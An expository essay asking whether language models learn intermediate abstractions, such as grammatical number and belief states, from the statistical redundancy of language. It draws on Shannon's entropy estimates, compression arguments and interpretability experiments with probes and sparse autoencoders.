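# Do language models learn intermediate abstractions from the redundancy of language?

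## What do redundancy, compression and abstraction mean here?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. It can do this well because language is redundant, meaning that spelling, grammar and subject matter all narrow down what can follow. Researchers also find quantities inside these networks that track features the training text doesn't label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A natural guess is that the redundancy of language explains these quantities. Whether anyone can test this guess depends on what "redundancy", "compression" and "abstraction" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

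### Entropy and redundancy

The strict sense of redundancy comes from Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a source of text as a random process that emits one symbol after another, and looked for a measure of how uncertain the next symbol is. His measure, the entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

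where $p_i$ is the probability of symbol $i$ and the unit is the bit. Take his example of a source that picks independently among the letters A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. Four equally likely letters would give 2 bits, the most that four symbols can carry. The ratio of actual to maximum entropy is therefore 7/8, and Shannon defined redundancy as one minus that ratio: here 1/8, or 12.5%. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 turn this into a real saving, because they use 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, where a code with two digits for every letter uses 2.

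All the redundancy in that example comes from unequal letter frequencies. In language, much of it comes from context, and another of Shannon's toy sources shows the difference. It has three letters. The letter after A is B with probability 4/5 or C with probability 1/5. The letter after B is A or B with equal probability. The letter after C is A (1/2), B (2/5) or C (1/10). Someone who knew only how often each letter occurs would face about 1.25 bits of uncertainty per letter, out of a maximum of 1.58, so the redundancy would be about 21%. Also knowing the preceding letter would reduce the uncertainty to 0.93 bits and raise the redundancy to about 41%.

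The 0.93 bits is this source's entropy rate, the average uncertainty per symbol that remains once all earlier text is known. (One letter of history is enough here. English is not so obliging.) The drop from 1.25 to 0.93, about 0.32 bits, is the mutual information between neighbouring letters: how many bits knowing one saves in describing the other. In symbols,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

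where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ for someone who knows $Y$. The formula is symmetrical, so the later letter is as informative about the earlier one as the other way round. For ordinary English, Shannon's early estimate of the redundancy was roughly 50%, counting only context of up to about eight letters.

Linguists also use "redundancy" for information that a text expresses more than once. In the Spanish phrase *los árboles verdes* ("the green trees"), the article, noun and adjective all mark the plural. This repetition is also redundant in Shannon's sense, because a reader who has seen *los árboles* can predict the adjective's plural ending, which therefore adds few bits. The U after a Q in English is almost entirely redundant in Shannon's sense, though it repeats no meaning. When a writer restates a point in new words, the meaning is repeated, but many of those words are still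 hard to predict. From here on, "redundancy" has Shannon's sense, and agreement like that in *los árboles verdes* is one of its sources.

Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Redundancy is a property of the statistics of symbols, and its definition leaves open whether a predictor needs anything like a concept to exploit it.

### What a language model computes

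Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The network turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example "We were sitting on the river bank", where attention carries information from "river" to "bank" and so distinguishes the side of a river from the financial institution. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

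These vectors, at every layer and position, are called activations, or hidden states in many papers, and they differ for every text. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, and they stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the current position into a probability for every token on the list.

Training consists of running the network over a very large body of text, comparing its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights so that this token becomes more probable. Nobody tells the network what a noun or a plural is. The only target is the loss, the average over all $n$ tokens of minus the log probability of the right answer:

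$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

with $q$ for the model's probabilities and $x_i$ for the token at position $i$.

### Why prediction amounts to compression

That loss is also a code length, measured in bits. A token takes 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, and 3 bits if the model gave it probability 1/8, because 1/8 is $2^{-3}$. Arithmetic coding turns these lengths into binary digits. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that part in the same way for the token after it. A token with probability 1/8 leaves an interval one eighth as wide, so it takes three more binary digits to specify a number inside it. Because the final interval's width is the product of all the token probabilities,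 the code for the whole text is within a bit or two of the sum of the token lengths. A receiver with a copy of the same model can repeat every division and recover the text exactly.

Minimising the loss and minimising the compressed length are therefore the same task. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that current training methods "use a maximum-compression objective". The idea goes back to at least 1951, when Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had a person guess a passage letter by letter, writing a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every miss. Of 129 letters, 89 became dashes. Shannon pointed out that no information is lost, since an identical twin who made the same guesses could restore the passage from the dashes and the remaining letters.

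Averaged over text from the source, a model's code length equals the source's entropy plus an excess caused by mismatches between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can remove only this excess, so the average can't fall below the entropy. A network that treated 50,000 possible tokens as equally likely would need 15.6 bits for each token. If it uses fewer bits after training, the difference is the redundancy it has learned to exploit.

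### Three things called compression

So far "compression" has meant shortening text without loss, which language models do very well. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, to compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia file to 8.9% of their original size. The standard program gzip compressed them to 32.3%.

A model's success at compressing text is no evidence that it holds its knowledge of language in a compact form. A receiver needs the model to decompress the text, and when Delétang and colleagues included the weights in the compressed size, Llama's result rose from 8.9% of the original text's size to 1,408.9%. At two bytes per weight, the model is fourteen times as large as the text. A small transformer with 3.2 million weights did worse on the text alone (17.0%) but hardly changed when the weights were included (17.7%). One shouldn't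 read too much into Llama's 1,408.9%, because the weights would add proportionally less to a longer text, and another method counts the training program instead of the weights.

"Compression" can also mean discarding information from the activations. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network might keep the fact that the subject is plural but discard which noun it was, which would lower the mutual information between the activations and the earlier words. This is lossy, unlike arithmetic coding, and the equivalence between prediction and compression does not require it. In principle, a network could carry every earlier word to its last layer and still predict well. The equivalence therefore shows that a language model can be used to shorten text, but not that the model compresses text into concepts.

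### When an internal variable counts as an abstraction

An intermediate abstraction is a variable inside the model that comes between the words and the prediction. It must group different wordings that are alike in some respect, an observer must be able to read it from the activations, and the model's predictions must depend on it. Each of these criteria is a matter of degree.

Grammatical number is a convenient candidate for an intermediate abstraction. One example is "The keys to the cabinet are", from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), a study of an older type of network. The verb has to agree with "keys", the head of the subject, even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb, and any number of words can separate the head from the verb. If a model continues with "are", that isn't enough to establish that it has a variable for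 number, because it might have stored the phrase.

Grouping means that the candidate should take one value for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The men in the park", and another for "The key to the cabinets". A unit that responds only to the word "keys" fails because it would miss "The men in the park". A unit that responds to any plural noun does group different wordings, but it fails because it would also respond to "The key to the cabinets", which takes a singular verb.

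The usual tool for reading information out of a model's activations is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label such as "plural" from them. Solinsky and Pakhomov instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much larger learned set. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, they found separate features for a plural noun, for a plural main subject and for producing a plural verb. These look very much like a series of steps from the word to the prediction. Solinsky and Pakhomov concede that deciding whether such features are the model's real units takes human judgement.

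To test whether a model *uses* an abstraction, researchers have to intervene by changing its activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as it should. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from a plural subject noun, the model produced singular verbs. They also found more features that mark plural nouns than features that affect the verb, so some of the plural features that researchers can detect play no part in agreement. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested six larger models and found that a single direction in the activations governs the choice between "is" or "was" and "are" or "were". Removing that direction degraded agreement, and reversing it swapped the verb's number.

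Grammatical number therefore passes the test, though the model may not represent it as a grammar book would suggest. Solinsky and Pakhomov got much weaker effects from features for the singular than from those for the plural, and they infer that Pythia marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. This may be compatible with Schiffman's reversible direction, even though that looks like a symmetrical switch between two values, because the presence and absence of a mark can also lie at opposite ends of one direction. The experiments also intervened at different places in the sentence.

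### The chain from redundancy to abstraction

The claim is that the redundancy of language creates a pressure to predict, because every regularity a model exploits lowers its loss, and that the model forms abstractions under this pressure. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that split its probability evenly between "is" and "are" would have a loss of one bit at the verb, while a model with a reliable variable for whether the subject is singular or plural would have almost none.

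Each link can fail. Redundancy need not produce any usable pressure. Shannon mentions a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output has zero entropy and is therefore completely redundant, yet the frequencies of the digits don't help predict the next one. A regularity may also be so rare, or save so few bits, that the model never learns it.

Pressure to predict need not produce abstractions. Shannon generated text by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before. He thought one resulting sequence, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", was "not at all unreasonable". His procedure has no variable for grammatical number or topic, so it would tend to choose "is" after "cabinet" even where the sentence needs a plural verb. Errors like this create pressure to learn more than word pairs, but a model with billions of weights can also store a great many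 cases individually. Schiffman notes that training constrains how a model maps inputs to outputs but generally not how it computes that mapping internally.

A model may contain an abstraction for reasons other than redundancy. The architecture might favour it, or a tokenizer that splits off the plural "s" might mark number directly in the input. Finding a variable for number in a trained model therefore doesn't establish where it came from. To find out, researchers have to change the redundancy of the training text and check whether the variable changes too.

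## How redundant is natural language, and at what distances?

If redundancy pushes models towards abstractions, the amount of redundancy and the distance between related words both matter. If all of a language's regularities fell within three or four letters, a model would need little more than a table of short letter sequences to capture them. English is usually estimated to be about 80% redundant. Most of that redundancy comes from the last hundred characters or so of context, and a small remainder comes from text as far back as anyone has measured.

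### Shannon's guessing game

The subject who produced 89 dashes out of 129 letters had one guess at each letter. To estimate the entropy, Shannon needed to know how many guesses each letter took, so he had a subject keep guessing until they got it right. One passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The first R of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the V took 17, but the subject got each of the next three letters on the first guess. Over the whole passage, 79 of the 102 characters (including spaces) took one guess, and eight took more than five.

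Like the dashes, the guess numbers carry as much information as the letters, and that gives bounds on the entropy. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that the subject finds on guess $i$, and $F$ is the uncertainty per letter for a given length of context, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i .$$

The upper bound is the entropy of the guess numbers, ignoring any pattern in their order. The true entropy equals the lower bound only if, at every point in the text, all the letters that are still possible are equally likely.

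Shannon took a hundred short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. The subject's first guess at the next letter was right 60% of the time with 14 letters of context and 80% of the time with about a hundred. The table gives Shannon's estimates for an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, with the redundancy that follows from each. The second, third and fourth rows come from published frequency tables, and the last two come from the guessing experiment.

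| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the alphabet | 4.75 | 0% |
| Letter frequencies | 4.03 | 15% |
| One preceding letter | 3.32 | 30% |
| Two preceding letters | 3.1 | 35% |
| 14 preceding letters | 1.2 to 2.1 | 56 to 75% |
| About 100 preceding letters | 0.6 to 1.3 | 73 to 87% |

Shannon summed this up as about one bit per letter and a redundancy of "roughly 75%". One bit out of 4.75 implies a redundancy closer to 79%, and later writers usually credit him with 80%. His data, based on a hundred samples, are too noisy to distinguish between these figures. For example, his upper bound rises from 1.7 bits with 13 letters of context to 2.1 bits with 14, which can't happen with an ideal predictor. He also remarked that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry generally led to somewhat poorer scores.

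Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that, outside degenerate cases, neither bound converges on the true entropy however long the guessing game goes on. They had their subjects bet on the next letter instead, at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who stakes a quarter of their capital on the right letter multiplies that capital by 27/4, so its growth reveals the probabilities behind the bets. A language model outputs its probabilities directly, so it doesn't need to bet.

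### The same estimate from a language model

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 925 short stories from Reddit and found an average code length of 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) counted about four characters per token in narrative text with current tokenizers. Together, these figures give about 0.92 bits per character, a redundancy of about 81% relative to the maximum of 4.75 bits per character for a 27-symbol alphabet.

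The redundancy percentage depends on the alphabet assumed. Scheibner and colleagues used 93 characters, including the capitals, digits and punctuation found in real stories. The maximum entropy for that alphabet is 6.54 bits per character, against which the same 0.92 bits would be a redundancy of 86%. Bits per character are a safer unit, though the measured value is still only an upper bound on the entropy of the text.

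### How far back context helps

Shannon suspected that structure across paragraphs and chapters would raise the redundancy further, but he couldn't measure it. Scheibner and colleagues did so by running four models with between one and eight billion weights over long documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, and averaging the code length at each distance from the start. At 100 characters the results were within Shannon's bounds. The code length then declined slowly and was still falling at about 10,000 characters. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The fourth, which the researchers had trained themselves with at most a hundredth as much text, did worse but showed the same trend over the shorter contexts it could handle.

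About half of the decline came from tokens that the model could predict with near certainty, which grew more common as the context lengthened. Wikipedia articles showed a continuing decline too. Poetry had much longer codes, and their length seemed to approach a plateau, though Scheibner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to the poems themselves or to how the models' training data covered them.

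In this design, a token with 10,000 characters of context also stands 10,000 characters into its document, and later passages might be easier to predict than openings whatever the context. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) removed this problem by scoring the same 32 tokens repeatedly, doubling the amount of preceding text each time. It used 500 old library books and 500 long scientific documents, cut off at about 131,000 tokens. The code length fell with every doubling and never levelled off, though each doubling saved roughly a fifth less than the one before. Theories of how fast models learn also involve this kind of regular decline. In computer code and formal proofs, the saving per doubling held steady or rose over the first few hundred characters before it shrank.

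These reductions in uncertainty are real but small compared with those from nearby text. As context grew from 16 tokens to about 100,000 characters, the models' uncertainty in books fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token, or about a third of a bit per character. In Shannon's estimates, the first hundred letters of context removed about 3.5 bits per character.

Some of what distant text contributes depends on its order. When Lufkin and colleagues shuffled the earlier text in blocks, leaving the nearest block in place, it became less useful, and more so with small blocks than with large ones. A mere list of the words used so far would have survived the shuffling. (A model that has rarely seen a shuffled book may also just be bad at using one.)

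Scheibner and colleagues also found long-range structure without relying on a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given separation and computed the mutual information. Most of it disappears within five or ten characters, but a small amount remains over thousands. In the web text, a tenfold increase in distance reduces this remainder by only about a quarter. In Wikipedia, it is weaker and drops more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

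A correlation between distant characters doesn't mean that one depends directly on the other. Both might reflect a latent variable that holds for the whole document, such as its topic. A reader who sees more of the text would estimate that variable more accurately, which would explain a falling code length without any long-distance links between particular words. Scheibner and colleagues consider this idea but note that, once the reader knew the variable, the remaining uncertainty would have to be below half a bit per character. Knowing the topic alone seems unlikely to reduce it that far. De Giuli (2026) suggests a richer latent variable in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*. He treats each document as the product of its own slightly different grammar, which the reader gradually works out. If he is right, the code length would eventually level off.

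Models are slow to learn long-range structure. Scheibner and colleagues tracked their model through training and found that its code length at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its code length at long contexts improved much more gradually. We would expect this if distant text saves so few bits, since the training signal for using it is then weak.

### Hilberg's hypothesis and excess entropy

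In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes. The dozen points lay roughly on a straight line, and Hilberg conjectured that the entropy $H(n)$ of a block of $n$ characters grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ (Dębowski, 2018, *Excess entropy in natural language*). The uncertainty per character would then shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times more context would cut it to a tenth. In the limit, the entropy rate would be zero and English would be completely redundant.

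The decline that Scheibner and colleagues measured is much slower than this. Dębowski considers a zero entropy rate unrealistic, although he adds that "we may be wrong". He prefers a weaker hypothesis about excess entropy, which is the mutual information between a block of $n$ characters and the next block of the same length:

$$E(n) = 2H(n) - H(2n).$$

Suppose that $H(n) = hn + cn^{\beta}$, where $h$ is the entropy rate, $c$ is a positive constant and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The terms in $h$ cancel:

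$$E(n) = 2hn + 2cn^{\beta} - 2hn - c(2n)^{\beta} = (2 - 2^{\beta})\,c\,n^{\beta}.$$

Excess entropy can therefore grow without limit whether or not the entropy rate is zero. The relaxed form of Hilberg's hypothesis is that it grows as a power of $n$. Lufkin and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents, somewhat above Hilberg's 0.5. The exponent depends on the estimation method, since an earlier study using a general-purpose compression method found about 0.95. Researchers also haven't settled whether the growth follows a power law. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) argues that the growth is closer to logarithmic at the lengths anyone can study, and leaves the value of the entropy rate open.

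So the missing plateau doesn't mean that English becomes perfectly predictable. The code length may be settling very slowly towards some positive value. What growing excess entropy does count against is a source with a small memory. If a machine with $k$ hidden states produced the text, its past could influence its future only through its current state, and $E(n)$ could never exceed $\log_2 k$. For a million states that is 20 bits. Lufkin and colleagues estimate that adjacent stretches of a book, each about 65,000 characters long, share at least 1,280 bits or so. A single list of states would need $2^{1280}$ entries to account for that, whereas 1,280 independent yes-or-no variables have exactly that many combinations. It seems far more natural to think of a source that keeps track of many separate things. (Spread over the second stretch, on the other hand, 1,280 bits come to just 0.02 bits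 per character.)

Dębowski proposes that those things are independent facts, such as the details of a novel's invented world. He argues that texts keep returning to a large stock of such facts and describe them mostly consistently. For example, if a character becomes a widow in chapter one of a novel, chapter ten will be slightly easier to predict. He proved, for suitably idealised texts, that if the number of facts grows as $n^{\beta}$, then the excess entropy must grow at least as fast. The theorem doesn't establish the converse, so growing excess entropy doesn't prove that facts are the cause.

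### Can the structure of meaning account for the figure?

None of this explains why the redundancy should be near 80% rather than 50% or 95%. Zhong and colleagues think the figure comes from the way meaning is nested. A story consists of episodes, an episode of events, and so on down to phrases and words. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, split each of the 925 stories into at most $K$ coherent chunks, then split each chunk in the same way until it reached single tokens or chunks that it left whole. This produced a "semantic tree" for each story.

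Their theory replaces these cuts with random ones. To split a chunk of $n$ tokens, it places $K-1$ dividers at random among them, with every arrangement equally likely. Dividers may be adjacent, which leaves some chunks empty, so the number of arrangements is

$$Z_K(n) = \binom{n+K-1}{K-1}.$$

With three tokens and $K=2$, the single divider can produce chunks of sizes 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3, each with probability 1/4. If one chunk is empty, the text counts as unsplit and the process stops. A chunk of two tokens gets its own divider, which can fall in any of three places. That makes eight possible trees, with an entropy of 1.94 nats. For long texts the entropy grows in proportion to length. At $K=4$ the rate is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 that Llama 3.3 needed to encode the stories themselves.

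Zhong and colleagues chose $K=4$ by comparing the chunk sizes in 50 stories with the theory's predictions, not to get this match. The mismatch in chunk sizes (0 is perfect) was 0.054 at $K=4$ and between 0.11 and 0.17 when $K$ was 2, 3, 5 or 6. In earlier work on memory for stories, they had also proposed four as a plausible limit on how many points a reader can hold in mind. In other genres the best $K$ was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people and 6 for modern poetry, and the code lengths rose in the same order. This ordering across four genres is harder to dismiss as coincidence than a single match, though anything else that makes poems harder than children's stories could produce the same ranking.

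The match has weaknesses, though. The theory fits randomly cut text, with a mismatch of 0.031, even better than it fits the semantic trees. In 26 stories that a linguist had divided into clauses, the semantic trees recovered 73% of the clauses as single chunks, while random cuts recovered less than 2%. But the entropy calculation uses only the sizes of the chunks, not whether they match units of meaning.

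It also counts only the shapes of trees, not the words that fill them. If a text determines its tree, then the entropy of the text is the entropy of the tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. Assigning 2.5 of the 2.56 nats per token to the tree would leave 0.06 for choosing the words. That can't be right, because the shape of a tree comes nowhere near determining the words of a story, so real trees must vary much less than random ones. Part of the excess comes from counting the same tree more than once. Several of the eight trees in the three-token example differ only in which chunk is empty, a distinction that no text contains. Merging them leaves five trees and lowers the entropy from 1.94 to 1.36 nats.

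The agreement with Shannon that Zhong and colleagues cite doesn't help much either, because several values of $K$ give results within his bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At four characters per token, their formula gives about 0.76 bits per character for $K=3$, 0.9 for $K=4$ and 1.0 for $K=5$.

A language model split the texts into trees, under a prompt that set the maximum number of chunks. For very short spans, the researchers had to supply numbered tokens because models often failed to split them. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also gave a best fit of $K=4$ for the Reddit stories, which is reassuring, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may partly reflect the tendencies of the model that made them, and that their theory leaves out word choice, syntax and knowledge of the world.

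They didn't examine any model's activations, and even an exact match between the two entropies wouldn't show that Llama represents trees. Redundancy measures how much of a text is predictable, and many different procedures can reach the same code length. Shannon's subject, guessing the text of a Jefferson biography with a dictionary available, and Llama 3.3, predicting Reddit stories, both scored near one bit per character, but this doesn't show that they predict in the same way.

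## Why would predicting text call for abstractions?

The best reason to expect abstractions in a predictor is that a description of English that sorts words into kinds is far shorter than one that lists each word's behaviour separately. The difference in length is easy to show with arithmetic. It's harder to show that a network trained only to predict will learn anything like the shorter description.

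### The cost of a table

A simplified version of English agreement might have 2,000 noun forms (such as "key" and "keys") and 1,000 verb forms (such as "is" and "are"). A table showing which nouns can be the subject of which verbs would need a yes or no for every pair, or two million bits. Marking each form as singular or plural takes 3,000 bits, plus a rule that the marks must match. The table is more than 600 times as long but contains no extra information, because its 2,000 rows follow just two patterns, one for singular nouns and one for plural nouns.

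The marks also cover pairs the learner has never seen. If it sees "axolotls" once, before "are", it can mark the word as plural and predict how it combines with the other 999 verb forms. A learner that fills in the table instead would have evidence for only one entry in that row.

The minimum description length principle turns this into a score. In the two-part form that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use, the best model $H$ of a text $x$ is the one that achieves

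$$L(x) = \min_{H}\,\bigl[\,L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)\,\bigr],$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the other term is the code length of the text given the model. Suppose that knowing the subject's number saves one bit at each verb. The marks then pay for themselves after about 3,000 verbs of text. The table needs two million verbs, and its total stays nearly two million bits higher however long the text gets.

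However, training minimises only the second term, so the loss doesn't penalise a network for having a long description. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because language models train largely on text they haven't processed before. A network that has learned something like the marks does better on every new pair from then on, while a network with a table improves only on pairs it has already seen. Training therefore rewards fast generalisation, which short descriptions often bring, but it doesn't reward short descriptions as such.

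### Which contexts can a predictor treat alike?

Grammatical number is a property of words, but a language model has to work with whole contexts. A perfect predictor can treat two contexts as the same exactly when they give every possible continuation the same probability. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that several fields arrived at this idea independently, including reinforcement learning and computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction.

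A hidden Markov model, for example, moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far, and it contains all the information those symbols provide about future symbols.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. It has three states, according to which of these comes next. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief after symbol $x$ is

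$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the machine, starting in one state, emits $x$ and moves to another. Multiplying the numerator by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up its entries, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with no idea which state the machine is in, so each state has probability 1/3, and then sees a 1. The state that emits the fixed 0 can't have produced it. The state that emits the fixed 1 would always produce it, which contributes 1/3, and the random state would produce it half the time, which contributes 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 that the 1 came from the fixed-1 state and 1/3 that it came from the random state. The machine has since moved on one step, so it is about to emit the random digit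 with probability 2/3 or the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance of a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Different texts can lead to the same belief. The digits 1101, for example, leave the observer with the same belief as 01. Two beliefs can also differ even when they give the same forecast for the next digit. The next digit is equally uncertain after 10 and after 01, but only after 01 does the observer know that the digit after next will be 0. A predictor that stored only its forecast for the next digit would lose that information.

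### Do transformers carry belief states?

A recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed set of numbers. To predict perfectly, it must keep in those numbers everything from the past that bears on the future, because it can't go back to earlier tokens. A transformer's attention has access to every earlier token in its context, so it could in principle work out whatever it needs afresh at each position. Shai and colleagues admit that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one such source perfectly, although no linear map recovers the beliefs from its activations. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a transformer to carry belief states in a simple form, and whether trained transformers do so is a question for experiments.

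Shai and colleagues first demonstrated this. They trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise from Mess3 form a fractal inside it. They used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations that matched these points, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

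In Mess3, though, the belief and the next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so the network might have represented only the probabilities. A second source separates the two. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's representations with the distances between the true beliefs, and got an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95. For next-digit probabilities it was 0.31. They found the full geometry only when they took all the layers together, since the last layer needs only the next-digit probabilities.

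How a transformer gets there depends on its architecture. The update rule works through a text in order, but attention combines all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 and found that attention computes an approximation,

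$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \bigl[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\bigr],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Each symbol contributes its own correction, as if the others weren't there. The feed-forward network then bends the result into nearly the right shape.

The theory also predicts the attention weights. Let $x$ be the chance that the source moves to each of the other two states. A symbol's influence should then be multiplied by $1-3x$ with each step back. For $x = 0.15$ this factor is 0.55, and the measured weights shrank at roughly that rate. When $x$ exceeds 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with a single attention unit, or head, predicted worse and represented the beliefs incompletely. A transformer with two heads, one supplying the positive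 corrections and one the negative, didn't have this problem.

### From toy sources towards language

English is far more complex than a source with three hidden states. A book seems to involve about 1,280 yes-or-no variables, and a single belief covering every combination of them would need far more numbers than any network could hold. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer would keep separate beliefs instead. They ran five small sources in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens, with no sign in the text that there were five sources. A joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10 in total. The trained transformer used about 10, and a larger one with room for all 242 gave similar results.

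Keeping separate beliefs about the sources loses no accuracy as long as the sources are independent of each other once the tokens are known. When the researchers broke this condition, the network still learned separate beliefs first, losing some accuracy, and only later added dimensions. Separate beliefs about 1,280 yes-or-no variables would need 1,280 dimensions, which would fit in the 4,096 numbers that a current open model such as Qwen3.5-9B has at each position. This is a best case, because real linguistic variables surely aren't that independent.

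Researchers have also begun experimenting with full-sized models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which were new and unlikely to be in the training data. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with another, the predictions generally shifted to match the new belief. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect.

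The high $R^2$ values make the models look somewhat better than they are, because the probes also did surprisingly well on letters with little or no dependence between them. The models' predictions were also typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues note that a model could reach this accuracy with a rule of thumb about recent letters, without any belief state, which is why they needed the interventions.

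A sequence of Fs, Qs and Vs isn't natural text either. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) came closer by having a language model write 400,000 short documents while a program nudged its activations along one of eight unrelated features. The features were arranged in a ring, and at each token the program had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-weight transformer on the text alone and used a probe to compare its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer. The probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the active feature 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

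This support is weaker than it appears. A control model learned from text with the same eight features, but each feature could switch to any other, so there was no ring to learn. It still reached 0.41 on the same documents, so the probe was mostly picking up which feature was active. Only the remaining 0.08 or so seems to reflect what the model learned about how the hidden states follow one another. That gap closed in the part of each document before the first switch, where learning how the states follow one another doesn't help.

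In ordinary text nobody knows the true hidden states, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the shapes that beliefs about them would form. Beliefs about three alternatives fill a triangle, and beliefs about four fill a tetrahedron. Levinson found 13 groups of features with such shapes in Google's Gemma-2-9B. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did on at least one of two tests. According to the paper's listed figures, none of three random groupings met this standard, though a caption says one did.

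One of the five groups appears to track grammatical person, and it gave the highest score when Levinson steered the model from one corner to another. But that score was 0.42, against 0.36 for the best random grouping, and the text near the group's "second person" corner was hard to recognise as second person. Levinson calls the results preliminary, which seems right. There is good evidence that transformers form belief states when the source is simple, but only hints that they do so for English.

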